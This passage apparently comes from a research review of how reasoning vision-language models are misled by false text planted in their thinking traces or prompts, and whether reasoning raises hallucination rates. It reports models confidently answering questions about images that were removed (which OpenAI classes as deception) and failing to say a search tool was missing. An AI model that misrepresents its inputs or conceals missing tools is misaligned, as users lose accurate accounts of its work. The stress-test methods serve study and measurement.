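Each model in VisualSwap continues its own trace, so the misleading text differs between the two models in a pair and is usually longer for the Thinking model. To test the effect of length, Shi and colleagues kept only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the old trace before swapping the image. Accuracy fell as they kept more. On one collection of mostly geometry problems, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 96.5% with none of the old trace, 58.5% with the first quarter, 39.0% with half and 22.5% with all of it.

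When the researchers kept the same share of both traces, the Thinking model's score still fell more. Averaged over the four collections, keeping the first quarter of the trace lowered the 235B Thinking model's score by 21.3 points and its Instruct sibling's by 4.6. But a quarter of a long trace can contain as much text as the whole of a short one, so these results don't rule out length as the explanation. Keeping the whole Instruct trace lowered the Instruct model's score by 19.9 points, about as much as a quarter of the Thinking trace lowered the Thinking model's. If the Thinking traces were about four times as long, the same amount of old text would have lowered both scores about equally. In the 8B pair, the drops were 16.6 points with a quarter of the Thinking trace and 22.5 with the whole Instruct trace. Ruling out length would take a comparison at equal numbers of tokens.

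In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on the same image pairs and also found an association with length. They sorted each model's traces into four groups by length. On average, the models repeated the old answer in 31% of cases with the shortest traces and 46% with the longest. Since harder questions tend to produce longer traces, this doesn't show that length itself caused the difference.

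The gap also shrank when the Instruct models reflected more. Shi and colleagues swapped the image after the model had started to reflect in its own words, instead of adding the sentence about checking. The Instruct models needed a system prompt to make them reflect. The two 8B models then did about equally badly, at 34.9% for Instruct and 35.2% for Thinking. The 235B models stayed further apart, at 53.1% for Instruct and 35.3% for Thinking.

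### When the user asks for the check

In another version of VisualSwap, Shi and colleagues closed the old response and added a new user message asking the model to examine the image again. They kept the new image and the old reasoning the same. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's score rose from 34.1% to 85.4%, close to the 88.8% it scored without any old reasoning. The Instruct version's score rose from 61.3% to 77.9%.

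This almost eliminates the gap. The 235B Thinking model scored 3.4 points lower than it did without an old trace, and the 235B Instruct model scored 3.2 points lower. In the 8B pair, the Thinking model lost 8.5 points and the Instruct model lost 10.9. The old trace is just as long in this version, so a long trace isn't enough to mislead the Thinking models. They can read the new image, but they rarely use it to overturn their reasoning in the middle of a response.

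The researchers also tested parts of this change separately on the 235B Thinking model. Adding only the markers that separate turns raised its accuracy to 37.9%, and writing a warning about a mismatched image into the model's own response raised it to 47.8%. Both effects were much smaller than that of a real request in a new turn. Such a request may also give the model information, since a user who asks for a second look often suspects a mistake.

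### Repeating the old answer

After a swap, a wrong answer could be the old answer or a new mistake, so Fan and colleagues counted the two separately. For each model, they used only the image pairs where the model answered correctly about both pictures when it saw them without any old reasoning. The update rate is the share of responses that give the new picture's answer. The old-answer rate is the share that give the previous picture's answer, so it measures how often the model follows the cue.

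In one of their experiments, the old trace appears as a finished earlier response, and a new user message asks the question again. They ran this with the new image and with no image. Three models come in matched variants.

| Model | Update rate with the new image, Instruct / Thinking (%) | Old-answer rate with no image, Instruct / Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.9 / 22.6 | 70.8 / 53.3 |
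| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.0 / 31.8 | 82.9 / 56.6 |
| Kimi-VL | 56.9 / 52.5 | 97.2 / 96.7 |
| Average | 53.9 / 35.6 | 83.6 / 68.9 |

With the new image, the Thinking models gave the right answer less often. But with no image, when the old trace was the only evidence, the two Qwen Thinking models were less likely to repeat the old answer. If they simply relied more on their earlier text, they should have repeated it more often. Fan and colleagues conclude that the Thinking models' weakness appears specifically when a current image conflicts with old reasoning.

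The figures for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking complicate this conclusion. With the new image present, the model gave the new answer in 22.6% of cases and the old one in 7.0%. About 70% of its responses matched neither, so most of its failures to update did not come from following the cue. Its update rate is also far below the 67.5% accuracy that Shi and colleagues found for the same model when a user asked it to check, even though Fan and colleagues used only questions the model could solve. One possible cause is a limit on response length. Fan and colleagues capped responses at 256 tokens in another experiment, and a similar cap here would have cut off many of the model's responses before they reached an answer.

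The evidence for cue following is clearer when the model continues its old response, as in the main version of VisualSwap. In that version, Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct repeated the old answer in 27.6% of cases and Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking in 56.2%. For the 32B models, the figures were 19.6% and 47.2%. Responses that matched neither answer can't account for this gap, because even if all of those from the Instruct models had repeated the old answer, their rates would have been only about 50% for the 8B model and 41% for the 32B model.

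The promise to check made almost no difference, since the rates changed by less than one point when Fan and colleagues replaced it with "Let me continue the reasoning".

These rates vary between experiments in the same paper, though. In another experiment that continued the old response, Fan and colleagues deleted either the evidence in the old trace or a similar amount of filler. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the old-answer rate was 73 points lower with the evidence deleted than with filler deleted. The rate with filler deleted must therefore have been at least 73%, compared with 27.6% in the experiment above. By the same reasoning, both 32B variants had rates above 81% with filler deleted, so their rates differed by at most 19 points. The Instruct models can evidently be misled about as badly as the Thinking models under some conditions.

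The deletions also help show which part of a trace misleads models. Across all 16 models, deleting the evidence instead of filler raised the average update rate from 15.8% to 59.5% and lowered the old-answer rate from 77.1% to 14.6%. Deleting the stated final answer barely changed which answer the models preferred. But the study defined evidence broadly, as any sentence that contained a number or a word such as "line" or "because", so deleting it removed most of the substance of a trace.

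Repeating the old answer can also affect later work. After questions with numerical answers, Fan and colleagues asked a follow-up, such as what double the quantity would be. When a model had repeated the old answer, 54% of its follow-up answers were based on the old quantity, compared with 9% when no old trace was present. When a model had corrected itself, it rarely used the old quantity, but its accuracy on the follow-up was still lower than without the old trace (54% versus 73%).

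### Errors the models made themselves

One experiment in *Recompute or Reuse?* avoids the artificial swap by using questions that each model had answered wrongly in normal use. Fan and colleagues asked each model to look at the same image again, with or without its faulty trace in the context.

| Model | Errors corrected with the faulty trace / without it (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
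| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 34.7 / 52.9 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 20.8 / 46.1 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 42.3 / 61.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 25.6 / 52.0 | 26.4 |

Keeping the faulty trace prevented about a third of the corrections the Instruct models would otherwise have made, and about half of those the Thinking models would have made. The Thinking models were again affected more, though the gap is smaller than in VisualSwap, and here the image never changed. However, the models were correcting different sets of errors. Thinking models make fewer mistakes, and the ones they do make may be harder to correct.

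Comparing the same model with thinking on and off would have avoided the differences in training between these variants. Four of the 16 models in the study, from the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 families, have a thinking mode, but Fan and colleagues ran them only with thinking off.

### A single false sentence

Lyu and colleagues leave the image unchanged and insert one false sentence at the start of the thinking trace, such as a claim that a tennis player's black shorts are blue. The test has 1,000 photographs, 1,000 charts and 1,000 competition mathematics problems printed as images. In the charts and mathematics problems, the false sentence misstates one of the values.

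They tested ten open-weight reasoning models and counted only the questions that a model answered correctly both with no planted sentence and with a true one. As a further control, they tried a neutral sentence about examining the image carefully. The table gives averages over the ten models. The last column uses only questions that a model could solve both from the image and from a written version of the same information.

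| Material | Correct after neutral sentence (%) | Correct after false sentence (%) | Gave the answer implied by the false sentence (%) | Correct after false sentence, from image / from text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94.3 | 49.8 | 46.0 | 50.1 / 85.7 |
| Charts | 96.0 | 69.1 | 19.8 | 69.5 / 78.7 |
| Printed mathematics | 93.6 | 77.6 | 14.3 | 78.2 / 86.9 |

One false sentence overturned about half of the models' correct answers about photographs. Gemma-4-26B still answered 84% of these questions correctly, while ERNIE-4.5-VL answered only 16% correctly. Uncertainty about the image doesn't explain the errors, because even when a model had originally given the correct answer a probability of at least 99%, it recovered that answer only 47.5% of the time on average.

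False statements may be easier to notice in charts and mathematics because a false number often clashes with other numbers or leads to an odd result. A wrong colour for a pair of shorts usually looks as plausible as the right one.

For photographs, models recovered much more often from text than from images. The text was a description of the scene, written without seeing the question. If the description left out the relevant detail, the researchers added a clause stating it, which probably made the detail easier to find. In a sample of 500 questions, 110 descriptions needed such a clause. The advantage of text was 48.7 points on those questions and 30.5 on the rest, so most of it remains without the added clauses. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, did better with images, recovering on 59% of the questions from images and 52% from text.

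The wording of the planted sentence also mattered. Starting it with "Looking at the image" usually made recovery less likely. On a subset of 250 photographs, ERNIE-4.5-VL's recovery fell from 15.1% to 1.4% and Kimi-VL's from 16.9% to 4.5%. Models may be less likely to check the image when the sentence claims that this has already been done. When Lyu and colleagues instead added a sentence proposing to check the claim against the image, recovery on photographs rose in all ten models, but only by 2 to 15 percentage points.

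Moving the false sentence from the trace to the user's prompt helped some models and hurt others. On the same subset of photographs, Kimi-VL's recovery rate rose from 17% to 64% and ERNIE-4.5-VL's from 15% to 62%, while Gemma-4-26B's fell from 84% to 37%. The average changed little, from 47.1% to 51.5%. How well a model resists false captions from a user therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it handles errors in its own reasoning.

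The experiment didn't include a non-reasoning model for comparison, so it can't show that reasoning makes models easier to mislead in this way. An instruct model has no thinking trace, but researchers could put the same false sentence at the start of its visible answer. Instruct models may be vulnerable to this too. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was vulnerable when its response began with its own misled explanation of a recoloured photo, although the misleading cues were still in the prompt.

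### Planted errors without images

Text-only reasoning models usually recover from a planted error. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine of them on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. They cut each model's own correct reasoning trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and inserted a disruption, such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. They then let the model continue eight times. A model passed if at least five attempts reached the right answer.

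Most models passed the test on nearly all problems. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, and early disruptions did more harm than late ones. In one example, a model reads an invented rule about multiplying by nine, writes "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and goes back to the original problem. The disruption that most consistently lowered accuracy was an error-free paraphrase of the trace that expressed doubt less often. The models then continued in that style, usually wrote less, and made more mistakes.

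These results fit the high recovery rate that Lyu and colleagues found when the evidence was in text. But the two tests differ in the position of the false statement as well as the form of the evidence. Von Recum and colleagues planted an error after the model had done some correct work, which stayed in the context, whereas the false sentence in the photograph test came first.

Models do worse when most or all of the trace is misleading. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started models off with reasoning they hadn't written. Some of these traces contained mistakes that led to a wrong answer, and others solved a slightly different question or an unrelated one. All three kinds substantially lowered accuracy. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably with the wrong solutions, but the models still did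 much worse than when they started from scratch. These long planted traces are closer to VisualSwap, where everything the model has written supports the old answer.

Models were often better at spotting a problem than at recovering from it. When Yang and colleagues showed models an irrelevant reasoning trace and asked whether it solved the question, most correctly said no. When the same kind of trace was in their own thinking, they tended to continue it. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to do this when the irrelevant text was short.

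This limits what we can learn from the one close comparison between a reasoning model and an instruct model in these text studies. Von Recum and colleagues gave the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-30B a set of solutions and asked them to find the first mistake in each. The Thinking version did better on all five tasks, averaging 65% to Instruct's 47%, although the difference was less than a point on two of them. Reasoning training seems to help a model find errors in text when asked to, but the experiment doesn't show whether it also helps the model abandon an error in its own reasoning.

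## Do reasoning models hallucinate more when nobody misleads them?

The idea that reasoning models hallucinate more became widely known in April 2025 through OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (a system card is a developer's report on a new model's safety tests). OpenAI (2025) reported a hallucination rate of 33% for o3 on a test called PersonQA, about twice the 16% of the older o1. The prompts contained no planted false statements. Later tests have given conflicting results on whether reasoning makes hallucination more common, partly because they measure different errors, such as misremembering a fact, misreading the input, describing something that isn't in a picture, or wrongly predicting what will happen next.

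### PersonQA and later system cards

PersonQA consists of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. The same card covers SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. It gives an accuracy and a hallucination rate for each test. The table treats both as shares of all questions and counts the remainder as questions the model declined to answer. The card doesn't state this outright, but it is consistent with the two rates, which often add up to less than 100% and never to more.

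| Test and model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong among answers given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 25 |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 36 |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 57 |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 | 48 |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 | 51 |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 | 80 |

On PersonQA, o3's answer rate was 29 percentage points higher than o1's, with correct answers up 12 points and wrong answers up 17. OpenAI's explanation is that o3 "tends to make more claims overall". A larger share of o3's answers were also wrong, but this doesn't show that o3 knew less, because the questions o1 declined were probably harder.

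Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer costs. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, then per 100 questions

o1's score = 47 − 16c

o3's score = 59 − 33c

The models o1 and o3 are equal when c is 12/17, or about 0.71. A user who would rather have a guess than nothing is better off with o3, while one who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one is better off with o1.

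The comparison can't show how reasoning affects hallucination, because o1 and o3 are both reasoning models. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, doubted that the result deserved the dozens of headlines it received. He knew of no further published details about PersonQA. OpenAI wrote that the cause needed more research.

Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) included non-reasoning models, which answer directly, in its SimpleQA results. In this table, GPT-4o and gpt-5-main are non-reasoning models, and the rest are reasoning models.

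| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44 | 52 | 4 |
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| gpt-5-main | 46 | 47 | 7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

Here the full-size reasoning models gave fewer wrong answers than the non-reasoning models of the same generation. (OpenAI tested later versions of o3 and o4-mini than it had in April, so their figures differ slightly.) Between the two small models, the hallucination rate fell from 75% in o4-mini to 26% in gpt-5-thinking-mini. The newer model did not answer more questions correctly, but it gave fewer wrong answers because it declined to answer about half the questions.

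Results on real ChatGPT requests, with web browsing available, are similar. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 system card, reports that 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's. Slightly more of o3's responses contained a major error (22.0% against 20.6%), but o3 also made more correct claims per response. In the GPT-5 generation, the reasoning model was clearly better, with 4.5% incorrect claims against 9.6% for gpt-5-main. A language model with web access graded the responses, and its grades matched those of human reviewers on 75% of claims. The two GPT-5 models are separate models with different training, and they may also use the browser differently, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

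Hallucination has continued to fall in newer reasoning models. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the improvement was greatest at very low reasoning settings. The exact rates are less certain. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the launch post first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, and that OpenAI changed them to 2% and 9.4% within hours and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of questions in OpenAI's internal hallucination test.

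According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic separately measures two kinds of hallucination, false statements about the world and false statements about the input. Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty.

### Questions about a missing image

OpenAI also tested how models answer questions about missing images by removing all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. According to *Introducing GPT-5*, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with thinking.

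Both are reasoning models, so reasoning alone can't explain the 86.7%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks that it couldn't complete, including requests with important content removed, and rewarded it for admitting this. The earlier reward may have encouraged guessing, since a model that earns points only for correct answers scores at least as well by guessing as by admitting that it can't answer. The GPT-5 card lists overconfidence as one of the habits that reinforcement learning can teach.

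OpenAI classifies this behaviour as deception because the answer implies that the model has seen a chart. It also resembles being misled, since the question presupposes a chart. But the question doesn't suggest a particular wrong answer, and there is no chart to contradict one. The test therefore measures whether a model notices that evidence is missing, rather than whether it would trust text over a chart it could see.

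In a related test from the GPT-6 Astra card, the model receives a task that would normally need a web search but has no working search tool. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention that it couldn't search about ten times as often as Astra.

### Describing an image that is there

The best-known evidence that reasoning models are less accurate at visual perception comes from *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. They compared eight reasoning models, which other groups had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL models, with the original Qwen2.5-VL models. Two of the reasoning models have 3 billion parameters and six have 7 billion. The five benchmarks mostly test perception, with questions such as whether an object is present or how many people are in a picture.

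The reasoning models did worse overall at both sizes. On MMVP, which tests visual details that models often miss, the smaller base model scored 36.0 and its two reasoning versions scored 28.7 and 24.0. The larger base model scored 47.3, and its six reasoning versions scored between 43.0 and 47.0. The drop is large for the smaller reasoning models but only 0.3 points for the best larger one, which could easily be chance.

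Two of the study's examples show different kinds of error. In one, a reasoning model is shown four people with surfboards and counts three, an ordinary perceptual error. In the other, the models are asked whether a photo of an orange juice stand contains a cup. The reasoning model writes that nothing "explicitly" mentions cups, argues that a juice stand would probably have some, and answers yes. The base model correctly says that no cup is visible. The reasoning model's wording would suit a written description of the photo, and its answer comes from the language prior.

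Liu and colleagues attribute the higher hallucination rate to reasoning itself because it appears at both model sizes. But comparing sizes doesn't separate the effect of writing a thinking trace from the effect of each reasoning model's extra training, which used data that its base model wasn't trained on. When the team emptied the thinking traces, the models' scores on perception tasks fell further, which suggests that writing the trace isn't the whole problem.

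### Invented terms

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models on 62,411 invented terms and names, so any description a model gives of one is a hallucination. Jung and Gonen made them by recombining parts of real ones, for example turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models either whether a thing exists or what its meaning, date or place is. A second language model judged whether each response declined to answer, and every response that didn't decline counted as a hallucination.

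The table shows selected results for invented terms. The last column is the average of the published rates for meaning, date and place.

| Model | Asked whether it exists (%) | Asked about its meaning, date or place (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort (reasoning) | 4.1 | 60.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium effort (reasoning) | 2.4 | 38.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, distilled (reasoning) | 9.4 | 56.3 |
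| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 80.6 |

Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than non-reasoning ones. Most comparisons in their table support this, but Gemma 3, which isn't a reasoning model, hallucinated the most. The models also differ in more than whether they reason. The distilled DeepSeek model has 32 billion parameters and comes from a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, but the only Qwen2.5 model in the test has 7 billion. Size could matter, because the largest Qwen3 and Llama models hallucinated more than some smaller models from the same families.

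Some of the models with low rates are also just cautious. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 declined more often than most, even when the term was real. Responses that declined could still be inaccurate, and Jung and Gonen found that 11 of 64 contained a false statement about something else.

GPT-OSS's hallucination rate fell from 60.8% at low reasoning effort to 38.5% at medium. However, these rates cover only the responses that reached a final answer, and at medium effort the model often ran out of tokens first. If the unfinished responses were ones where the model was having trouble making up an answer, excluding them would make medium effort look better than it is.

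The two columns differ greatly for GPT-OSS. It nearly always recognised that a term didn't exist when asked directly, but often described the term as if it were real when the question assumed it existed. So PhantomBench partly tests how models handle false assumptions in a question, like the test by Sathyanathan and colleagues, in which thinking usually helped models reject false claims. In PhantomBench's closest comparison, between two effort levels of GPT-OSS, the model also did better with more thinking.

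### Claims that need a source

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models for longer answers on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. (The author of *Recompute or Reuse?* is a different Fan.) The models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and a second language model, playing the user, asked two follow-up questions. An automated judge then looked up and read the cited sources, and counted a claim as hallucinated if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, the judge instead checked whole responses for invented packages, functions and installation commands.

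Three models allow a comparison between thinking off (first figure) and on. None had web search.

| Model | Legal (%) | Research (%) | Medical (%) | Programming (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8 / 46.9 | 91.1 / 87.3 | 92.8 / 83.8 | 50.3 / 41.2 | 71.8 / 64.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4 / 33.5 | 79.4 / 75.3 | 72.7 / 74.0 | 36.8 / 32.2 | 58.8 / 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.4 / 55.7 | 90.1 / 88.6 | 89.0 / 88.1 | 67.8 / 74.6 | 75.8 / 76.8 |

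Thinking lowered the average hallucination rate by 5 to 7 points in the GPT models. Fan and colleagues see no meaningful difference on average between DeepSeek's two versions, DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Reasoner, but DeepSeek's rate fell slightly with thinking in three subjects and rose by 6.8 points in programming.

The rates are so high partly because a model without web access has to recall exactly what a paper or guideline contains, and a true claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source doesn't support it. On research questions, GPT-5.2 with thinking cited a faulty reference for 28% of claims, but the cited source didn't support the content of 74%.

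More reasoning effort did not consistently reduce hallucinations. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three levels tested. Models also cited more sources as effort increased, which gave them more chances to make a mistake.

A shorter test used 350 questions about obscure or invented facts, artworks and papers to examine when models decline to answer. GPT-5.2 declined more often with thinking than without, while DeepSeek declined less often. So the difference in readiness to guess between o3 and o1 isn't an inevitable result of reasoning. Readiness to guess varies between developers and has changed across OpenAI's models.

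### Bending facts to fit a request

Reasoning can also change the kind of error a model makes. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science. This is hard because much of the field's best-known work appears at conferences. The prompt required the models to fill in every field, including volume and page numbers, and to return only the list. The table shows how many references out of 250 fell into each group, first with little or no reasoning and then with reasoning.

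| Result | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate, even if not a journal article | 140 / 166 | 158 / 123 |
| Real paper with wrong details | 90 / 57 | 77 / 97 |
| No such paper | 20 / 27 | 15 / 30 |

Without reasoning, the models mostly ignored the restriction and listed real conference papers. With reasoning, they broke it far less often, but they more often presented a conference paper as a journal article. For example, a reasoning model attributed a real NeurIPS paper to an IEEE journal and invented an issue number. With reasoning, the share of such distorted references rose from 4.8% to 10.8% in GPT-5.2 and from 6.8% to 12.8% in Gemini.

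With reasoning, GPT-5.2 gave more fully accurate references and Gemini gave fewer. The increase in invented papers was statistically significant only for Gemini. The prompt gave the models no option to report that they couldn't find ten suitable articles, so the results may not apply where they have that option.

### Reading, remembering and predicting

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model reports what is in its own input, which the studies of recalled facts don't show. It comes from the team behind *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* and uses small simulated worlds where a program always has the right answer. In one world, the model reads text descriptions or text-character drawings of a grid of rooms with doors, objects, fires and floods. In another, it reads a chessboard drawn in text characters.

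Some questions are about what is visible now, such as whether an object is present or a chess piece is defended. Others require the model to remember earlier observations or moves, or to predict the consequences of an action. The table shows error rates for two Claude models with thinking off and on.

| World and type of question | Sonnet 4.6, off / on (%) | Opus 4.6, off / on (%) |
|---|---|---|
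| Grid, what is visible | 2.8 / 1.1 | 3.7 / 1.7 |
| Grid, earlier observations | 5.0 / 6.2 | 3.8 / 3.8 |
| Grid, consequences | 19.7 / 24.0 | 20.1 / 25.2 |
| Chess, what is visible | 33.3 / 10.7 | 28.0 / 22.7 |
| Chess, earlier moves | 31.3 / 8.3 | 29.2 / 2.1 |
| Chess, consequences | 49.0 / 44.0 | 50.0 / 48.0 |

Thinking reduced errors about visible content in both worlds, but it made predictions 4 to 5 points worse in the grid world. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer trace gives the model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states when it has to predict a future it can't observe.

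In chess, however, thinking slightly reduced errors about consequences, which we would not expect from that explanation. In a third test, based on long records of commands on a Linux computer, Sonnet's overall accuracy rose from 79.2% without thinking to 86.2% with the most thinking, and it improved on every type of question. The non-thinking models were also at a disadvantage because they usually had only 256 tokens for an answer, while thinking models had another 16,000 for reasoning.

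Notice boards in the grid world may help explain the exception. On some of the harder levels about consequences, the boards contain false information that contradicts what the model has observed, and the models often treated it as true. Even an accurate board could increase errors. On one level, Opus made errors in 42.0% of cases with an accurate board and 28.4% without one. The increase with thinking may therefore include some cue following as well as unprompted hallucination.

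### Does hallucination share a cause with cue following?

A high hallucination rate on recalled facts is a poor reason to expect that a model will follow a false caption. A model that follows a misleading cue gives too little weight to evidence it has. PersonQA questions provide no such evidence, so closer attention to the context wouldn't help. If a model can't recall where someone was born, its only good option is to decline, and a tendency to guess is enough to explain a wrong answer.

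The juice stand is a better candidate for a shared cause. The photo shows no cup, but the model argues in its trace that there should be one, and its answer follows that argument. This is close to what happened when Lyu and colleagues planted a false sentence in the trace, except that here the model wrote the false text itself. In both cases, the model relies on text in the trace over the image. The miscounted surfers fit this explanation less well, because the model misread the picture to begin with and its trace contained no correct statement for it to ignore.

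Prompts with invented terms, missing images or impossible requests for journal articles all assume something false, and the model produces an answer that fits the assumption. A model trained to be helpful might do this out of deference to the user, and might go along with a false caption for the same reason. But deference to a user can't explain why models repeat mistakes from their own reasoning.

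Wrong predictions begin as calculation errors, but any hallucination can mislead the model later in the same conversation. In HalluHard, 3% to 20% of the faulty references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. Hallucination rates tended to rise from turn to turn on the three subjects that required citations, but they fell in programming, perhaps because the follow-up questions were narrower.

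A direct test would measure both problems in the same models. HalluWorld's chess questions come closest. Liu and colleagues asked each question once with only the board and once with an added line of code that describes the position with two pieces swapped. Four models answered both versions with thinking off and on.

| Model | Errors with the board only, off / on (%) | Errors with the false line added, off / on (%) | Change, off / on (points) |
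|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.7 / 19.8 | 39.7 / 26.1 | 0.0 / +6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 / 24.7 | 33.0 / 25.9 | −0.3 / +1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.3 / 0.3 | 48.9 / 4.0 | +0.6 / +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.9 / 22.4 | 54.3 / 22.1 | −6.6 / −0.3 |

Thinking reduced errors in all four models when the prompt contained no false line. In three of them, adding the false line lowered accuracy only or mainly when the model was thinking. As in SciAux, the thinking mode started with more correct answers to lose, and it still made fewer errors than the non-thinking mode after the false line was added.

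The result is tentative. Each figure rests on about 348 questions, and if the sets of answers are treated as independent samples, none of the four differences between the modes exceeds 1.5 standard errors. The false line is also mostly true, with only two pieces out of place. It seems to have helped weaker models find legal moves, which hides some of the harm. The study reports only error rates, so it doesn't show how many of the new errors match the false position.

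Across all 18 entries in the chess test, the false line tended to hurt the models that hallucinated least. Seven of the eight with error rates below 25% on the plain board did worse when the line was added, compared with only one of the ten with higher error rates. If a single weakness caused both problems, the false line should have hurt the most error-prone models most. It didn't, at least partly because the weaker models had less accuracy to lose and more to gain from the true parts of the line.

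## Does the model stop looking, or reuse what it wrote?

When a false sentence in the thinking trace contradicts a photo, the model often follows the sentence, even though the photo stays in the context. One explanation is that the image tokens get less attention as the trace grows, until the answer depends mostly on text. Another is that the model continues the reasoning already in the trace instead of working out the answer again from the image. It could do this while still giving the image plenty of attention.

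The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the model's attention to the image has faded, giving the image more weight should help. If the model is reusing evidence it has already written, deleting or hiding that evidence should help more. Researchers have tried both, but each remedy also partly addresses the other problem.

### Measuring attention to the image

An attention head is one of the parallel attention operations in a layer. Shi and colleagues add up the weight that goes to image tokens and average it over the heads in a layer:

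image attention at step t = (1/H) Σₕ Σᵥ Aₕ(t, v)

Here H is the number of heads, and Aₕ(t, v) is the weight that head h puts on image token v when the model writes token t. In a layer with two heads, if one puts 6% of its weight on the image and the other puts 2%, the score is 4%.

Liu and colleagues, who found weaker perception in reasoning models, compared attention in one such model, R1-OneVision, and its base, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. R1-OneVision attended less to the image, especially in the deeper layers, and more to the user's instruction. The team then made R1-OneVision reason for longer by shifting its activations in a direction that separates long traces from short ones. In their example, a question about whether a picture contains a grey wall, the model attended even less to the image and more to the end of the instruction when the trace was longer.

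Trace length alone doesn't explain the change in attention. A longer trace leaves less attention for both the image and the instruction, but attention to the instruction rose. Shifting the activations could also have changed attention directly, regardless of trace length. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the team didn't test whether restoring attention would restore accuracy.

### The model's own check and the user's request

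VisualSwap, the image-swap test, gives a closer comparison, because a user's request to look again helped models far more than their own promise to check. Shi and colleagues measured attention to the image over the 100 tokens before and after each kind of prompt, in 100 cases. The table's attention figures, presumably in percent, are averages over the four middle layers they report. The last column shows how much more accurate the model was after the user's request than after its own promise.

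| Model | Attention before / after its own promise | Attention before / after the user's request | Accuracy gain from the user's request (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 2.1 / 4.1 | 2.1 / 5.9 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 2.3 / 4.2 | 1.6 / 5.2 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 1.0 / 1.9 | 1.0 / 2.7 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 1.0 / 1.6 | 0.5 / 2.0 | 51.3 |

Attention rose by 70% to 95% after the model's own promise in Shi and colleagues' figures, though they call the shift negligible. The user's request raised it further in all four models, which fits the idea that more attention helps.

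Comparisons between models, however, give little reason to think that lower attention to the image makes the Thinking models do worse. The Instruct models' attention to the image was about 45% higher after the user's request than after their own promise, compared with about 20% higher for the Thinking models, yet the Thinking models gained far more accuracy. After its own promise, the 8B Thinking model gave the image slightly more attention than its Instruct counterpart did, but scored 10 points lower. Attention scores from models with different weights may not be strictly comparable.

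### Attention in traces that go wrong

Lyu and colleagues asked whether attention differs between traces that follow a false statement and traces that recover from it. They ran the recorded traces from their planted-sentence test back through four of the models and measured attention to the image over the first 100 tokens after the false sentence.

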